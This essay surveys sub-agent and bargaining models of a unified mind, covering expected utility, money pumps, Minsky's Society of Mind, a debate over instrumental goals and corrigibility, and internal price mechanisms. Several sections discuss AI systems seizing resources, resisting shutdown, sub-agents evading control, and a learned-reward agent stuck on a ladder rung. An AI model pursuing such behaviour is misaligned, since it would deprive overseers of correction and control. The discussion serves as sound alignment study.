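# Bargaining and trade between sub-agents as a model of a unified mind

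## What it means to treat one mind as many agents

Some researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy model a single mind as a group of smaller agents. Each *sub-agent* is a part of the mind that one can usefully describe as pursuing its own goal. The sub-agents share one body and one supply of time and energy. In the version that borrows most from economics, they stay together by trading, bargaining and pooling their resources.

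The model addresses a practical problem that arises when several goals share one body. Suppose a household robot has to keep the floors clean and the plants alive with one battery and one arm. If it always switched to whichever job looked more urgent at that second, it could spend all day driving between the sink and the broom cupboard and finish neither. People with several goals face the same problem and mostly manage it, so something settles which goal directs the body, for how long, and how much the other goals are set back.

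Clean floors and live plants are the robot's *terminal goals*, which it pursues for their own sake. A full battery is an *instrumental goal*, which matters only because it helps the robot clean the floors and keep the plants alive. Two parts with different terminal goals can therefore agree that the battery should be full and still compete over how to use the charge.

### One utility function

The standard picture in decision theory has no parts in it. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If the robot's function gives 10 points for each clean room and 4 for each watered plant, it already contains the exchange rate (two and a half plants to a room), and nothing remains to negotiate. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility u of each possible outcome x by its probability p and adds up the results. The sum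 is the option's *expected utility*:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An *expected utility maximiser* picks the option with the highest sum. Suppose the battery is low, and the robot can either water five plants for certain or try to clean three rooms, with a 50% chance of finishing all three and a 50% chance of finishing none. Watering comes to 20 and cleaning to 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the robot waters the plants.

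The numbers need not come from introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the route that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took in 1944, which starts from preferences between lotteries (lists of outcomes with their probabilities) and asks four things of them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
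- Transitivity: if the first is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if three lotteries run from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

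An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for the zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This doesn't matter for a single agent, but it makes comparing two agents' utilities a problem, because their preferences don't determine how many units of one agent's utility equal one unit of the other's.

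Completeness is the condition that a mind with many goals seems most likely to break. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of expected utility theory, gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. This person has *incomplete preferences* because they prefer neither fruit but are not indifferent between them. Making one option slightly worse can distinguish this gap from indifference. If the apple cost a cent, someone who had been indifferent would choose the orange, while someone with a gap may still have no preference.

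### Minsky's society

The classic statement of the rival picture is *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Its prologue proposes building a mind from many little parts, each of them mindless. In his 1984 epilogue to the novel *True Names*, Minsky had already rejected the idea of a simple self at the centre, an inner entity with "pure and unmixed wishes, intentions, and goals".

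The idea grew out of work on a robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) recounts how Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built a machine in the late 1960s that looked at structures of children's blocks through cameras and copied them with a mechanical hand. No single method worked well even for this task. Vision alone, for instance, could rarely make out the shape of a block. The usual advice was to build a problem solver as a single agent. Allen Newell had written in 1962 that it should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net".

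Minsky's example is a child at play. One part of the child's mind, Builder, makes towers, but it does no physical work. *Hierarchies*, a section of the book, describes how Builder turns on three other agents called Begin, Add and End. Add then turns on Find, Put and Get, and so on down to agents that move the muscles. *The World of Blocks* adds a strict rule that no agent may itself be intelligent. Wherever an agent seems to need to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory is like the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that had a man hidden inside.

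This leaves each agent with modest powers. Singh puts them on the scale of a subroutine, a small piece of a computer program. An agent can switch other agents on and off and react to a few patterns among its neighbours. It cannot understand most of the others because they use different internal codes, so anything like haggling is impossible. Minsky (1988) concluded in *ONR Final Report 1988*, a summary for the US Office of Naval Research, that the parts mostly exploit one another's effects without knowing how those effects arise, and that the system needs managers to prevent conflicts over limited resources.

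In *Conflict*, Minsky gives the child a second agent, Wrecker, which likes to knock towers down. Wrecker may put Builder to work to have something to smash, and the two may then disagree about whether the tower is high enough. A long dispute weakens their common superior, Play-with-Blocks, against its rivals Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the dispute continues, it weakens Play as a whole, and Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky called this the principle of non-compromise, since the quarrelling agents lose control instead of settling on a middle position. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces the book's wording, which is that they are "dismissed".

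Managers can also pass a dispute on. In the excerpt *Papert's Principle*, Minsky describes an administrator that helps a child compare quantities. It outputs "more" when something looks taller and "less" when it looks thinner. When both cues are present, it gives no output, so other agencies decide.

The book discusses trade only near the end, as a conjecture. *Magnitude and Marketplace* suggests that groups of agents in the brain could keep accounts with one another in some scarce quantity, perhaps a chemical or a number that the brain computes. Minsky suspected that the pleasure of success is such a currency. He reasoned that agents need prices even more than people do, because they are worse at appreciating one another's concerns. But he disliked how prices discard information. *Quantity and Quality* points out that someone told only "thirteen" can't work out that it came from five and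 eight. Similarly, a mind that settles a question by comparing magnitudes has stopped thinking about the evidence.

Minsky therefore described the mind as a society of agents and hinted at a market among them, but he offered no theory of how they make deals. His theory was also little tested. Singh noted in 2003 that few people had tried to implement very much of it. Later proposals keep Minsky's premise but make the agents far more sophisticated. In one of these, Richard Ngo's coalitional agency, sub-agents both compete and cooperate, and are themselves made up of smaller sub-agents.

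Three terms from economics help describe parts that are clever enough to bargain. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If the robot fills its watering can while it is already cleaning beside the sink, the plant-watering part gains and the floor-cleaning part loses nothing. A *commitment* is an arrangement that makes a party keep a deal even after it would rather break it. Suppose the floor-cleaning part uses the battery today in exchange for letting the plant-watering part use it tomorrow. A timer that transfers control at midnight is a commitment, but a promise with nothing to enforce it is not. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each party does best by reporting its wants and beliefs truthfully. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what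 the prize is worth to it can't do better than to bid that amount.

### Three grades of unity

A mind counts as unified in a weak sense if no series of trades can drain it of resources. Gustafsson illustrates how a mind can fail this test with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 a swap. The candidate pays to move from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and ends up with his original contract and $60 less. He is called a *money pump* because nothing in his preferences stops him from repeating the cycle.

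A society of parts can fall into such a cycle even when every part is consistent. Suppose that Play, Eat and Sleep decided what to do by majority vote (Minsky did not propose this). Play ranks playing first, then eating, then sleeping. Eat ranks eating first, then sleeping, then playing. Sleep ranks sleeping first, then playing, then eating. Two of the three prefer playing to eating, two prefer eating to sleeping, and two prefer sleeping to playing, so the child as a whole has the same problem as the candidate.

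Foresight protects the candidate against the simplest pump. If he knows that the dean will offer C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ (contract A minus a small payment) for B, he can reason backwards. He would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave him with A⁻, and he prefers C to A⁻. He therefore accepts the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing.

Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers. The candidate holds A, and the dean offers A⁻ first. If he refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses that too, C. At the third offer he would swap A for C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, so he takes A⁻. Looking ahead has led him to pay for something he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

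An agent that could commit to three refusals would escape, though Gustafsson argues that this solution has its own problems. He also assumes that rationality cannot depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets such a dean. This seems fair as a standard for ideal agents, but it is weaker as a prediction about actual minds, because a cycle does its owner no harm if nobody exploits it.

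A stronger kind of unity requires the mind never to pass up a sure gain, meaning an available outcome that is better for one of its goals and worse for none than the outcome it settles for. A mind that meets this standard is also safe from the dean, because paying for A when A was free would mean passing up a sure gain. The reverse does not hold, because a mind that refused every trade would never lose money to anyone but would also turn down free improvements.

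A mind is unified in the strongest sense when it acts as one expected utility maximiser. It applies a single exchange rate between its goals to every choice, including gambles. If its utility rises as each goal is better met, it also never passes up a sure gain.

It is much less clear whether a competent mind must reach this last grade, because its preferences may be incomplete. Suppose the person with the apple swaps it for the orange, and then swaps the orange for the apple minus a cent. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet together they cost the person a cent for nothing. But the person need not make the second swap, and Gustafsson concedes that the scheme is an implausible way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up having only traded one fruit for the other. To show that the preferences themselves are irrational, he needs a further premise, that an irrational sequence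 of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. A person could also avoid the loss by adopting a rule never to accept a worse version of something already given up. That rule makes the present choice depend on unavailable options, and Gustafsson's argument assumes that such options should not matter. Much of the debate over committees that act only by unanimous consent is about whether such a rule is legitimate.

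### Describing choices and describing a mechanism

People often confuse the claim that a mind's choices can be described as if sub-agents made them with the claim that the mind's mechanism really contains sub-agents.

A person might refuse both to trade an apple for an orange and to trade an orange for an apple. Two inner parties, each with a veto, would produce exactly this behaviour, but so would ignorance about the fruit or a reluctance to spend time working out which is better. A record of choices can therefore support the claim that a two-party description fits, but the claim that two parties exist needs evidence about the mind's internal workings. For instance, if a robot that waters plants and cleans floors has a separate part for watering, disabling that part should ruin the plants and leave the floors more or less as they were.

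The single utility function raises the same doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Minsky has a word for each side of this ambiguity. Builder is an "agency" that knows how to make towers when seen from outside, and an "agent" consisting of a few switches that turn one another on and off when seen from inside. *The World of Blocks* treats both views as legitimate for different purposes.

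Describing a mind as many agents may be enough to predict its familiar choices, but the bargaining model is meant to do more. It includes commitments and incentive-compatible procedures, which are useful only if the parts can lie about what they want, go back on a deal or form a new alliance. Parts that exist only in a description cannot do these things.

### Four questions for each case

How far a particular mind or machine fits the bargaining model depends on the answers to four questions.

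1. What do the parts want? Builder and Wrecker disagree about what should happen to the tower. Two parts that disagreed only about how to build it would have a much easier problem.
2. What do they exchange? It could be control of the body, battery charge, votes or an internal currency. If they exchange nothing, and one part simply overrides another, the model has little to explain.
3. What makes a deal hold once one side has had its share? In Minsky's child nothing does, since the parts make no deals and the losers of a long quarrel just lose control.
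4. Does the whole act as one agent, and if so, is it merely safe from money pumps, does it also take every sure gain, or does it maximise a single expected utility?

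## A restaurant kitchen: sub-agents that share instrumental goals

The bargaining model is least needed for a mind whose parts all share the same final goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell compare such a mind to a restaurant kitchen. They work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and hoped the comparison would point to a kind of AI that avoids interfering with people.

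### From one cake to a whole kitchen

Suppose that someone's only terminal goal is to bake one chocolate cake. Nothing that happens afterward matters to her, so she wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake came out and the leftover milk ended up on the floor.

She then finds that she has no cocoa powder. Buying some is an instrumental goal, and it calls for more care than the cake did. If she melts the oven or smashes the eggs in her rush to the shop, she will have cocoa but won't be able to bake the cake. She wants the cocoa only for the cake, which also needs the oven and the eggs, so the errand has limits even if nobody writes them down.

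In the next version she is a chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, making it is now a means to that goal. She doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she has a reason to spare any ingredient or tool that a wide range of dishes might need. If she uses some of the eggs, she should put the rest where the other chefs will look for them, or tell them where the eggs are, because their searching would waste the restaurant's time.

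The same reasoning applies inside one mind if the chefs are its parts. Suppose the household robot had a single terminal goal, a well-kept house. Its plant-watering part would have good reason to leave some battery charge for cleaning the floors. The parts would not need to enforce deals, since a part that broke one would set back its own goal. If the parts also reasoned well, the whole would act as a single expected utility maximiser. The kitchen model therefore explains division of labour within a mind without any bargaining.

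### Hoarding plates and washing them

The argument matters to AI researchers because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different terminal goals will want many of the same means. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that makes paperclips both need energy and computers, and both need to keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The usual conclusion is that a capable AI would seize resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal was. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges that inference. Wentworth and Lorell accept that goals converge on the same means but draw a different conclusion for instrumental goals.

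In a restaurant kitchen, almost every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef whose terminal goal was to bake one cake might grab a stack of plates at the start of the shift and leave the others to manage. A chef who bakes for the restaurant's sake realizes that her colleagues will need plates too, so she avoids using them up and washes some when she is better placed to do it than anyone else.

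This behaviour resembles *corrigibility*. An AI is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes it as a safety net that would let developers test and improve AI systems whose goals are not yet quite right. It also warns that corrigibility is unusually difficult to train, and gets harder to train as systems get smarter. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, some corrigibility comes automatically with any goal that an agent holds only as a means.

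Even a sceptical reader of their post granted part of this. A mind that gives one of its parts the job of earning money needs to be able to stop that part before the pursuit of money harms whatever the money was for. A well-designed mind will therefore tend to build parts that it can interrupt and change.

So far the chef is considerate only towards people who serve the same terminal goal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that she might happily ruin a taxi driver in another city. To extend her consideration to more people, they suppose that plates, counter space and money are the only things that most goals in the restaurant depend on. A chef who keeps those three available will rarely get in the way of anyone in the restaurant, including people whose goals she doesn't share. They argue that an agent that kept available the resources most goals in the world depend on would be corrigible towards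 people in general.

### A mind with no terminal goal

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether the mind needs a terminal goal. A general-purpose mind has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so it might be simpler if its top-level goals were of the same kind and had the same limits. One reader called this "instrumental goals all the way up". Wentworth and Lorell expect such an AI to be better than one designed only to have a low impact on the world, because it would also make itself predictable and easy to question.

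In a reply to readers they added a little structure. Each instrumental goal is an optimisation problem with constraints. Put in symbols (their own sketch is in words), the mind looks for the plan x that

maximises gᵢ(x), subject to x being in Cᵢ

where gᵢ measures how well the plan achieves goal i, and Cᵢ is the set of plans that leave the mind's other goals within reach. Their hope is that Cᵢ will be roughly the same set for many instrumental goals and many terminal goals. A mind could then respect that common set and forget about the goal at the top.

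Shared constraints rule out some plans but give the mind no reason to start any of the others. In the kitchen, customers' orders supply that reason, and the orders matter because the restaurant has to succeed. One commenter asked what an agent with only instrumental goals would be optimising for, and no one in the thread gave a clear answer.

Another commenter drew the problem as a diagram with an arrow from each goal to the goal it serves. A terminal goal has no arrow leading out. If a mind has finitely many goals and none of them is terminal, the arrows must form a loop somewhere. For example, a video-game player might kill monsters to gain experience, and want experience to get better at killing monsters. In a person, this loop also serves some basic desire for achievement, but in an artificial mind it might not serve any further goal.

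The sceptical reader also described two ways to keep a subgoal from harming the larger goal. A planner can check each action against the larger goal before taking it. This requires a larger goal, and it takes much more work when many parts act at once, because the planner has to check combinations of actions. Alternatively, the planner can restrict each part to small, local, reversible changes, which needs no larger goal. But the reader expected fixed restrictions to fail in practice, since they tend either to leave gaps that a clever agent can exploit or to stop it from doing much at all. A corrigible agent normally avoids this problem by stopping to ask its *principal*, the person it answers to, but an agent whose goals are all instrumental may not have one.

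Wentworth and Lorell replied that they did not particularly expect hard constraints. They took up another reader's suggestion of an internal market and compared the limits to property rights that many different goals would divide up in the same way. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, making corrigibility the single top-level goal.

### Who owns the restaurant?

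The sceptical reader doubted that instrumental goals explain why the chefs are considerate. The chefs are working towards the same ends, and agents who know this about each other will coordinate and make their actions easy to read whether or not their goals are instrumental. This seems right, and it weakens the step to a mind with no terminal goal, because that step removes the shared ends that made the chefs considerate. The reader thought the important question was whether anyone could build an AI that behaves like a limb and keeps doing so once it is far more powerful than the person it belongs to. The reader also wished the story had included the restaurant's owner, since something has to steer the chefs towards their shared goal.

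He or she also predicted that an agent built only from convergent goals would be fairly easy to make and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the agent would do this only to the extent that it left most other goals unharmed. It might well build some robots on a large scale, but it would make them available and easy for others to use.

That answer depends on whose goals count among "most". A third reader described a camping trip where one camper began playing loud dance music in the woods late at night. The others saw no harm in it, since nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the reader was upset because the music was presumably ruining the sleep of the squirrels and pigeons. Most of the campers' goals don't depend on a quiet wood at night, so a rule that protects only common resources leaves the animals out, and protecting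 them requires someone who cares about them in particular.

Another commenter, not an author, largely accepted this. The constraints that keep a kitchen usable for chefs do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. The commenter hoped that a designer who relied on common constraints could specify the AI's goals much less precisely, though they would still have to specify something. On this more modest reading, the idea might help with an AI that already takes roughly the right people into account, but it cannot determine who those people should be.

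Good plans also sometimes break the rule against making other instrumental goals much harder. A head chef may close the restaurant for a few months to add seats and replace the ovens. This helps the restaurant succeed in the long term, but the other chefs can't cook or earn money there until it reopens. An agent that always followed the rule would never renovate, unless it could look ahead to the terminal goal that justified the disruption.

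The argument weakens further when other parties are adversaries. One commenter, who otherwise liked it, said it fails for policing and war. A bomb dropped on an enemy's factories also destroys whatever is nearby, because most powerful ways of affecting the world are indiscriminate. The chef's reasons for being considerate also reverse if someone in the kitchen is trying to ruin her cake. She would then do better to hide the eggs, keep her plans to herself and take all the plates she could carry.

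The last comment in the thread claims that other agents' goals would no longer constrain an agent so powerful that no rival could stop it. This objection doesn't apply to the original kitchen, because a chef who could overpower all her colleagues would still want them to cook so that the restaurant does well. It does apply if the chefs have separate terminal goals and behave well only because they need one another.

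### When a means becomes an end

Wentworth and Lorell's chef is careful because her goal is still a means to something else. Marklund and colleagues show how badly things can go when an agent comes to value a means for its own sake. They start with an AI assistant that watches its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them only for her health. In the first case it should serve vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

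Their central example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 each step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

An agent that always moves on spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. Its average reward per step is therefore

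(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, and that the designer gets every reward right except the one for the instrumental goal, which appears to be M/20, or 50, but is really −1.

| What the agent does | Average reward by the mistaken rule | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 50 | −1 |

An agent that follows the mistaken rule stays at the instrumental goal for ever, and no behaviour in this example has a worse true average than −1. The paper's first theorem generalises the point. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its *value*, roughly the reward that an agent can expect to collect from there onwards. A designer confuses the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and zero point, the agent's reward is

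(1 − β)r + βV

For any fixed β above zero, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make staying put the agent's best policy.

This confusion can come from ordinary training. A common method learns rewards from people's choices by assuming that people choose based on immediate reward. If they also consider what a state leads to, as Alice may have done with her vegetables, the method can learn V instead of r. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

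The problem arises in the example because the agent can reach the truly rewarding state only rarely, and can linger in a state that leads to it but gives little reward itself. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to later work. Still, many real tasks have both features. For instance, a therapist's patient recovers once, but can keep doing small exercises toward recovery indefinitely.

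The result supports the first half of Wentworth and Lorell's argument, since it shows an instrumental goal becoming harmful once it no longer serves the goal it was meant for, but it also makes the second half look riskier. If an agent has a terminal goal, its designers can at least say that the top rung is the wrong place to stop. A mind with only instrumental goals would have no such standard, so its good behaviour would depend entirely on getting the constraints right.

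### Closely and loosely managed parts

A February 2026 proposal replaces "instrumental" and "terminal" with a scale that runs from closely managed to unmanaged. For example, a mind that wants caffeine might start a sub-agent to get coffee, then decide on tea because the coffee machine is broken. An unmanaged coffee-getter would resist, perhaps by interfering with the part that was making tea, because agents generally pursue their goals. The mind therefore has a reason to control the sub-agent. It can limit the sub-agent's actions, make it report what it is doing and keep the power to shut it down.

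On this account, a goal looks instrumental when another part of the mind manages it closely, and terminal when nothing does. This has an advantage over the instrumental/terminal distinction because management comes in degrees, and researchers could, at least in principle, look for it in a mechanism. It also offers an explanation of how a sub-agent stays under control even when its aim differs from that of the mind that created it. But it makes that mind look more like Minsky's hierarchy of managers than a set of bargaining parties.

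According to the proposal, managing a sub-agent also makes it less useful, because a manager usually has to block many harmless actions to block a few bad ones. A mind can avoid this by selecting sub-agents that already value honesty and cooperation, and then leaving them alone. The evidence for this loss of usefulness is informal observation, so it is hard to know how large the loss is or how often trust would work better than management.

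### Persuasion and the missing mathematics

Wentworth and Lorell set out a plan for making their idea precise. Researchers would choose a class of optimisation problems, split some examples into subproblems, write down the constraints on each subproblem and check whether the same constraints recurred. Wentworth and Lorell also suggested training an AI system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks, to see whether it picked up the chefs' habits. In May 2026, Wentworth wrote that people "clearly do not have a proper verbal or mathematical understanding" of how a mind's parts avoid manipulating one another.

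He was replying to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post that suggests there is probably no precise definition. The post claims that people call something manipulation when they trace a person's action back to someone else's free will, which they imagine has no causes of its own. An AI that understood people well would see causes behind every decision, so it might find no natural line between manipulating someone and advising them.

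The post groups Wentworth and Lorell's proposal with attempts to minimise an AI's impact, and objects that these don't distinguish good advice from manipulation. Suppose one chef talks another out of making fish soup, either because she noticed the fish was off or because she wanted the burner. Either way she has changed her colleague's goal, so a rule against interfering with other chefs' goals treats the two cases alike. The objection is strong against the general proposal, in which the agent has to respect people who don't share its terminal goal. But if both chefs want the restaurant to succeed, that shared goal distinguishes the cases, because warning a colleague about bad fish helps the restaurant and tricking her out of a burner generally doesn't.

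Wentworth replied that general intelligence within a single mind probably works by splitting problems into subproblems and handing them to further copies of the same problem solver. One copy could often do its own job better by taking over another copy and making it work on that job too. A mind in which this kept happening would never finish anything complicated, so a capable mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

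The two then discussed someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater for an evening out. Very high heat would dry it in time but also shrink it. The post's author thought people avoid this mistake because the wish to look nice stays at the back of their minds while they think about drying. Wentworth answered that people often do lose sight of the larger purpose, as the drying task takes up more and more of their attention, including attention that should have gone to looking nice. The author agreed but added that people notice the failure afterwards and learn from it.

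Another commenter argued that human brains don't hand out subgoals to separate modules. They said recordings of brain activity suggest that most of the mind works on one subgoal at a time, and that people can work on two tasks at once only when the tasks use very different senses and movements. If so, the human kitchen has one cook who takes the orders in turn. A reply pointed out that this still leaves unexplained why people working on one subgoal don't consider actions that would harm their other goals. Someone who has to remember to buy food may set a reminder on their phone, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more.

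## A planner that sets prices for its own resources

A mind whose parts share one goal has no need to bargain, but it still has to work out which part gets what, and that can be a very large calculation. A reader commenting on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the post that the restaurant kitchen example comes from, imagined being a single AI in charge of an economy of robots. This AI is very capable, but it can't choose every motion of every robot in one joint calculation. The reader would therefore set up a "free market" inside the AI's head, with current prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. The AI would go through its decisions one at a time, look for changes that "make money" at those prices, and then adjust the prices.

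The reader called this market "just a calculation trick", and no money changes hands in it. The reader also guessed that a theorem lay behind it, probably one to do with Lagrange multipliers. A theorem does lie behind it, but it needs more conditions than the thread listed.

### Twelve hours and one price

Suppose the household robot has a single terminal goal, a well-kept house, and 12 working hours. Spending a hours on the floors adds 20a − a² to the value of the house, and spending b hours on the plants adds 16b − b². The planner has to

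maximise 20a − a² + 16b − b², subject to a + b = 12

A little more time on the floors is worth 20 − 2a per hour, and a little more on the plants is worth 16 − 2b. If these rates differed, the planner could gain by moving a few minutes from the job with the lower rate to the job with the higher one. The rates must therefore be equal at the best split. Both are 6 when the floors get 7 hours and the plants get 5. The total value is then 91 + 55 = 146, compared with 144 for an even split.

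That 6 is the *shadow price* of an hour, the value to a planner of one more unit of a scarce resource. Mathematicians call it the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. It is exact only for small changes. A whole thirteenth hour would add 5.5 rather than 6, because the rate falls from 6 to 5 over that hour.

Suppose the planner gives each job to a sub-agent and tells it only the price. The floor sub-agent chooses a to maximise 20a − a² − 6a, and asks for 7 hours. The plant sub-agent chooses b to maximise 16b − b² − 6b, and asks for 5. Each asks for exactly its share without knowing how many hours there are or that the other sub-agent exists.

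The planner still has to find the price of 6, which it can do by trial and error. At a price of 10, the sub-agents ask for 8 hours and leave 4 idle, so the price is too high. At 2, they ask for 16, which is 4 too many. If the planner changes the price by half the gap between the hours requested and the hours available, the price goes from 10 to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and approaches 6. If it changes the price by twice the gap, the price swings between 10 and 2 indefinitely. The economist Martin Weitzman described this general problem with planning by small adjustments in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974): the search is very slow if the steps are too small and never settles if they are too large. A planner that uses prices to save calculation has to account for the calculation this search takes.

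### The two welfare theorems

Another commenter supplied the mathematics. Every problem of allocating resources has a *dual*, a companion problem of valuing them. For the robot, the dual starts from any price p, works out the most that each sub-agent could gain after paying for its hours, and adds the value of the 12 hours at that price:

(20 − p)²/4 + (16 − p)²/4 + 12p

No split of the 12 hours can be worth more than this total, whatever the price. The total is 154 at a price of 10 and also at a price of 2. It is lowest at a price of 6, where it is 49 + 25 + 72 = 146, which equals the value of the best split. This equality is called *strong duality*, and it means the planner can look for the price with the lowest total instead of looking for the best plan directly.

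The commenter then brought in two results about markets. Under the first welfare theorem, if everyone trades at the same prices and demand matches supply, the outcome is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no Pareto improvement is available. Under the second, for any Pareto-optimal outcome, some set of prices will lead a market to it, provided that someone first divides the parties' starting resources suitably.

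The commenter gave two assumptions: agents never prefer less of a good to more, and what one agent wants does not depend on what the others have. The first is often easy to meet by redescribing the goods. For example, nobody wants more pollution, but a planner can price clean air instead.

The theorems also assume that the parties take prices as given. The second theorem and strong duality normally need *convexity* as well, which the commenter left out. Roughly, convexity means that a mixture of two workable plans is also workable, and that doing more of an activity never makes it more worthwhile per hour. Weitzman also assumes convexity when he claims that prices and direct orders can achieve the same results.

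### When no price works

That condition is easy to break. Suppose the robot has 12 hours before guests arrive tomorrow. Painting the hall is worth 40 and building a greenhouse is worth 36. Each takes 8 hours and is worth nothing unless finished.

| Price of an hour | Who asks for time | Hours wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5 | Hall and greenhouse | 16 |
| Between 4.5 and 5 | Hall only | 8 |
| Above 5 | Neither | 0 |

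At a price of exactly 4.5, the greenhouse breaks even, so demand could be 8 or 16. At exactly 5, demand could be 0 or 8. No price makes demand 12. Strong duality also fails, because the lowest value of the dual is 58 and the best plan is worth 40.

Anyone who looks at both projects together can see that the best plan is to paint the hall and leave 4 hours idle. A price of 4.75 would produce that plan, but a planner that cuts the price whenever it sees idle hours would soon have both projects' sub-agents asking for time. And 4.75 isn't a shadow price, since a thirteenth hour would add nothing. If a small job worth 3 an hour came up, it ought to get the idle time, but its sub-agent wouldn't ask for any at 4.75.

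Lumpy choices are a much less serious problem when there are many of them. With 1,204 hours and a few hundred eight-hour jobs of varying worth, the planner could set a price at which 150 jobs are worth doing, leaving the same 4 hours idle. The problem is bigger for a mind that has only one body and a few large decisions to make, such as whether to move to another country.

A price may also fail to settle if one party's demand depends on another's. In the thread's example, a rich man owns a designer handbag. A poorer person buys the same bag to look rich, so the rich man no longer finds it exclusive and gives his up. The poorer owner then loses interest too. Once nobody has the bag, it seems exclusive again and the cycle restarts. With two social media sites, the problem is instead that there are too many stable outcomes. Each site is worth more to a user when more people are on it, so a high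 price for either one could move everybody to the other.

The handbag cycle seems unlikely inside a planner with one goal, since none of its parts has a reason to look richer than the rest. The social media problem is more realistic. If all the robots benefit from using the same type of battery, prices could keep them on the type they started with, even if it was the worse one. The planner could compare the two types directly, but that would require some of the joint reasoning it uses prices to avoid.

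### Prices or fixed limits

The reader who proposed the internal market thought it could also handle side effects. A planner that understands its own plans would notice when one activity was harming another. It could then create permits for harms such as noise, heat or smoke, and charge for them.

Another reader replied that some harms would take more work to price than to avoid. Human civilisation responds to an AI's actions in complex and chaotic ways, so trying to work out the right charge for damage to the AI's reputation might be hopeless. The AI might do better to keep to a cautious limit and consider each exception separately. The reader still found the market picture mostly right, and thought it made hard limits less likely in general.

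Weitzman's paper gives a condition for choosing between ordering an amount and setting a price when a planner controls a single activity. The choice matters only when the planner is uncertain. A planner that knew everything would get the same result by ordering 7 hours of cleaning as by charging 6 an hour.

Suppose a planner wants a workshop to make about 20 batches of ball bearings. At that level, it expects another batch to be worth 10 and to cost 10, with the cost rising by 1 for each further batch. Every batch will actually cost 2 more or 2 less than expected, with equal probability, and only the workshop will find out which. If the planner orders 20 batches, it gets 20 either way. If it offers 10 per batch instead, it gets 18 when costs are high and 22 when they are low.

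Suppose first that each further batch is worth only 0.5 less than the one before. The price then does better by 1 on average, because the workshop makes more bearings when they are cheap to make. If each further batch is worth 3 less, the price does worse by 4, because running short is expensive and the surplus isn't much use. Weitzman's approximate formula for the average advantage of a price is

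Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of another batch, which is 4 in the example. C″ is how fast that cost rises (1), and B″ is how fast the benefit of another batch changes (−0.5 or −3). A price therefore does better than a fixed quantity when the cost of another batch rises faster than its benefit falls, and worse when the benefit falls faster. The planner's uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

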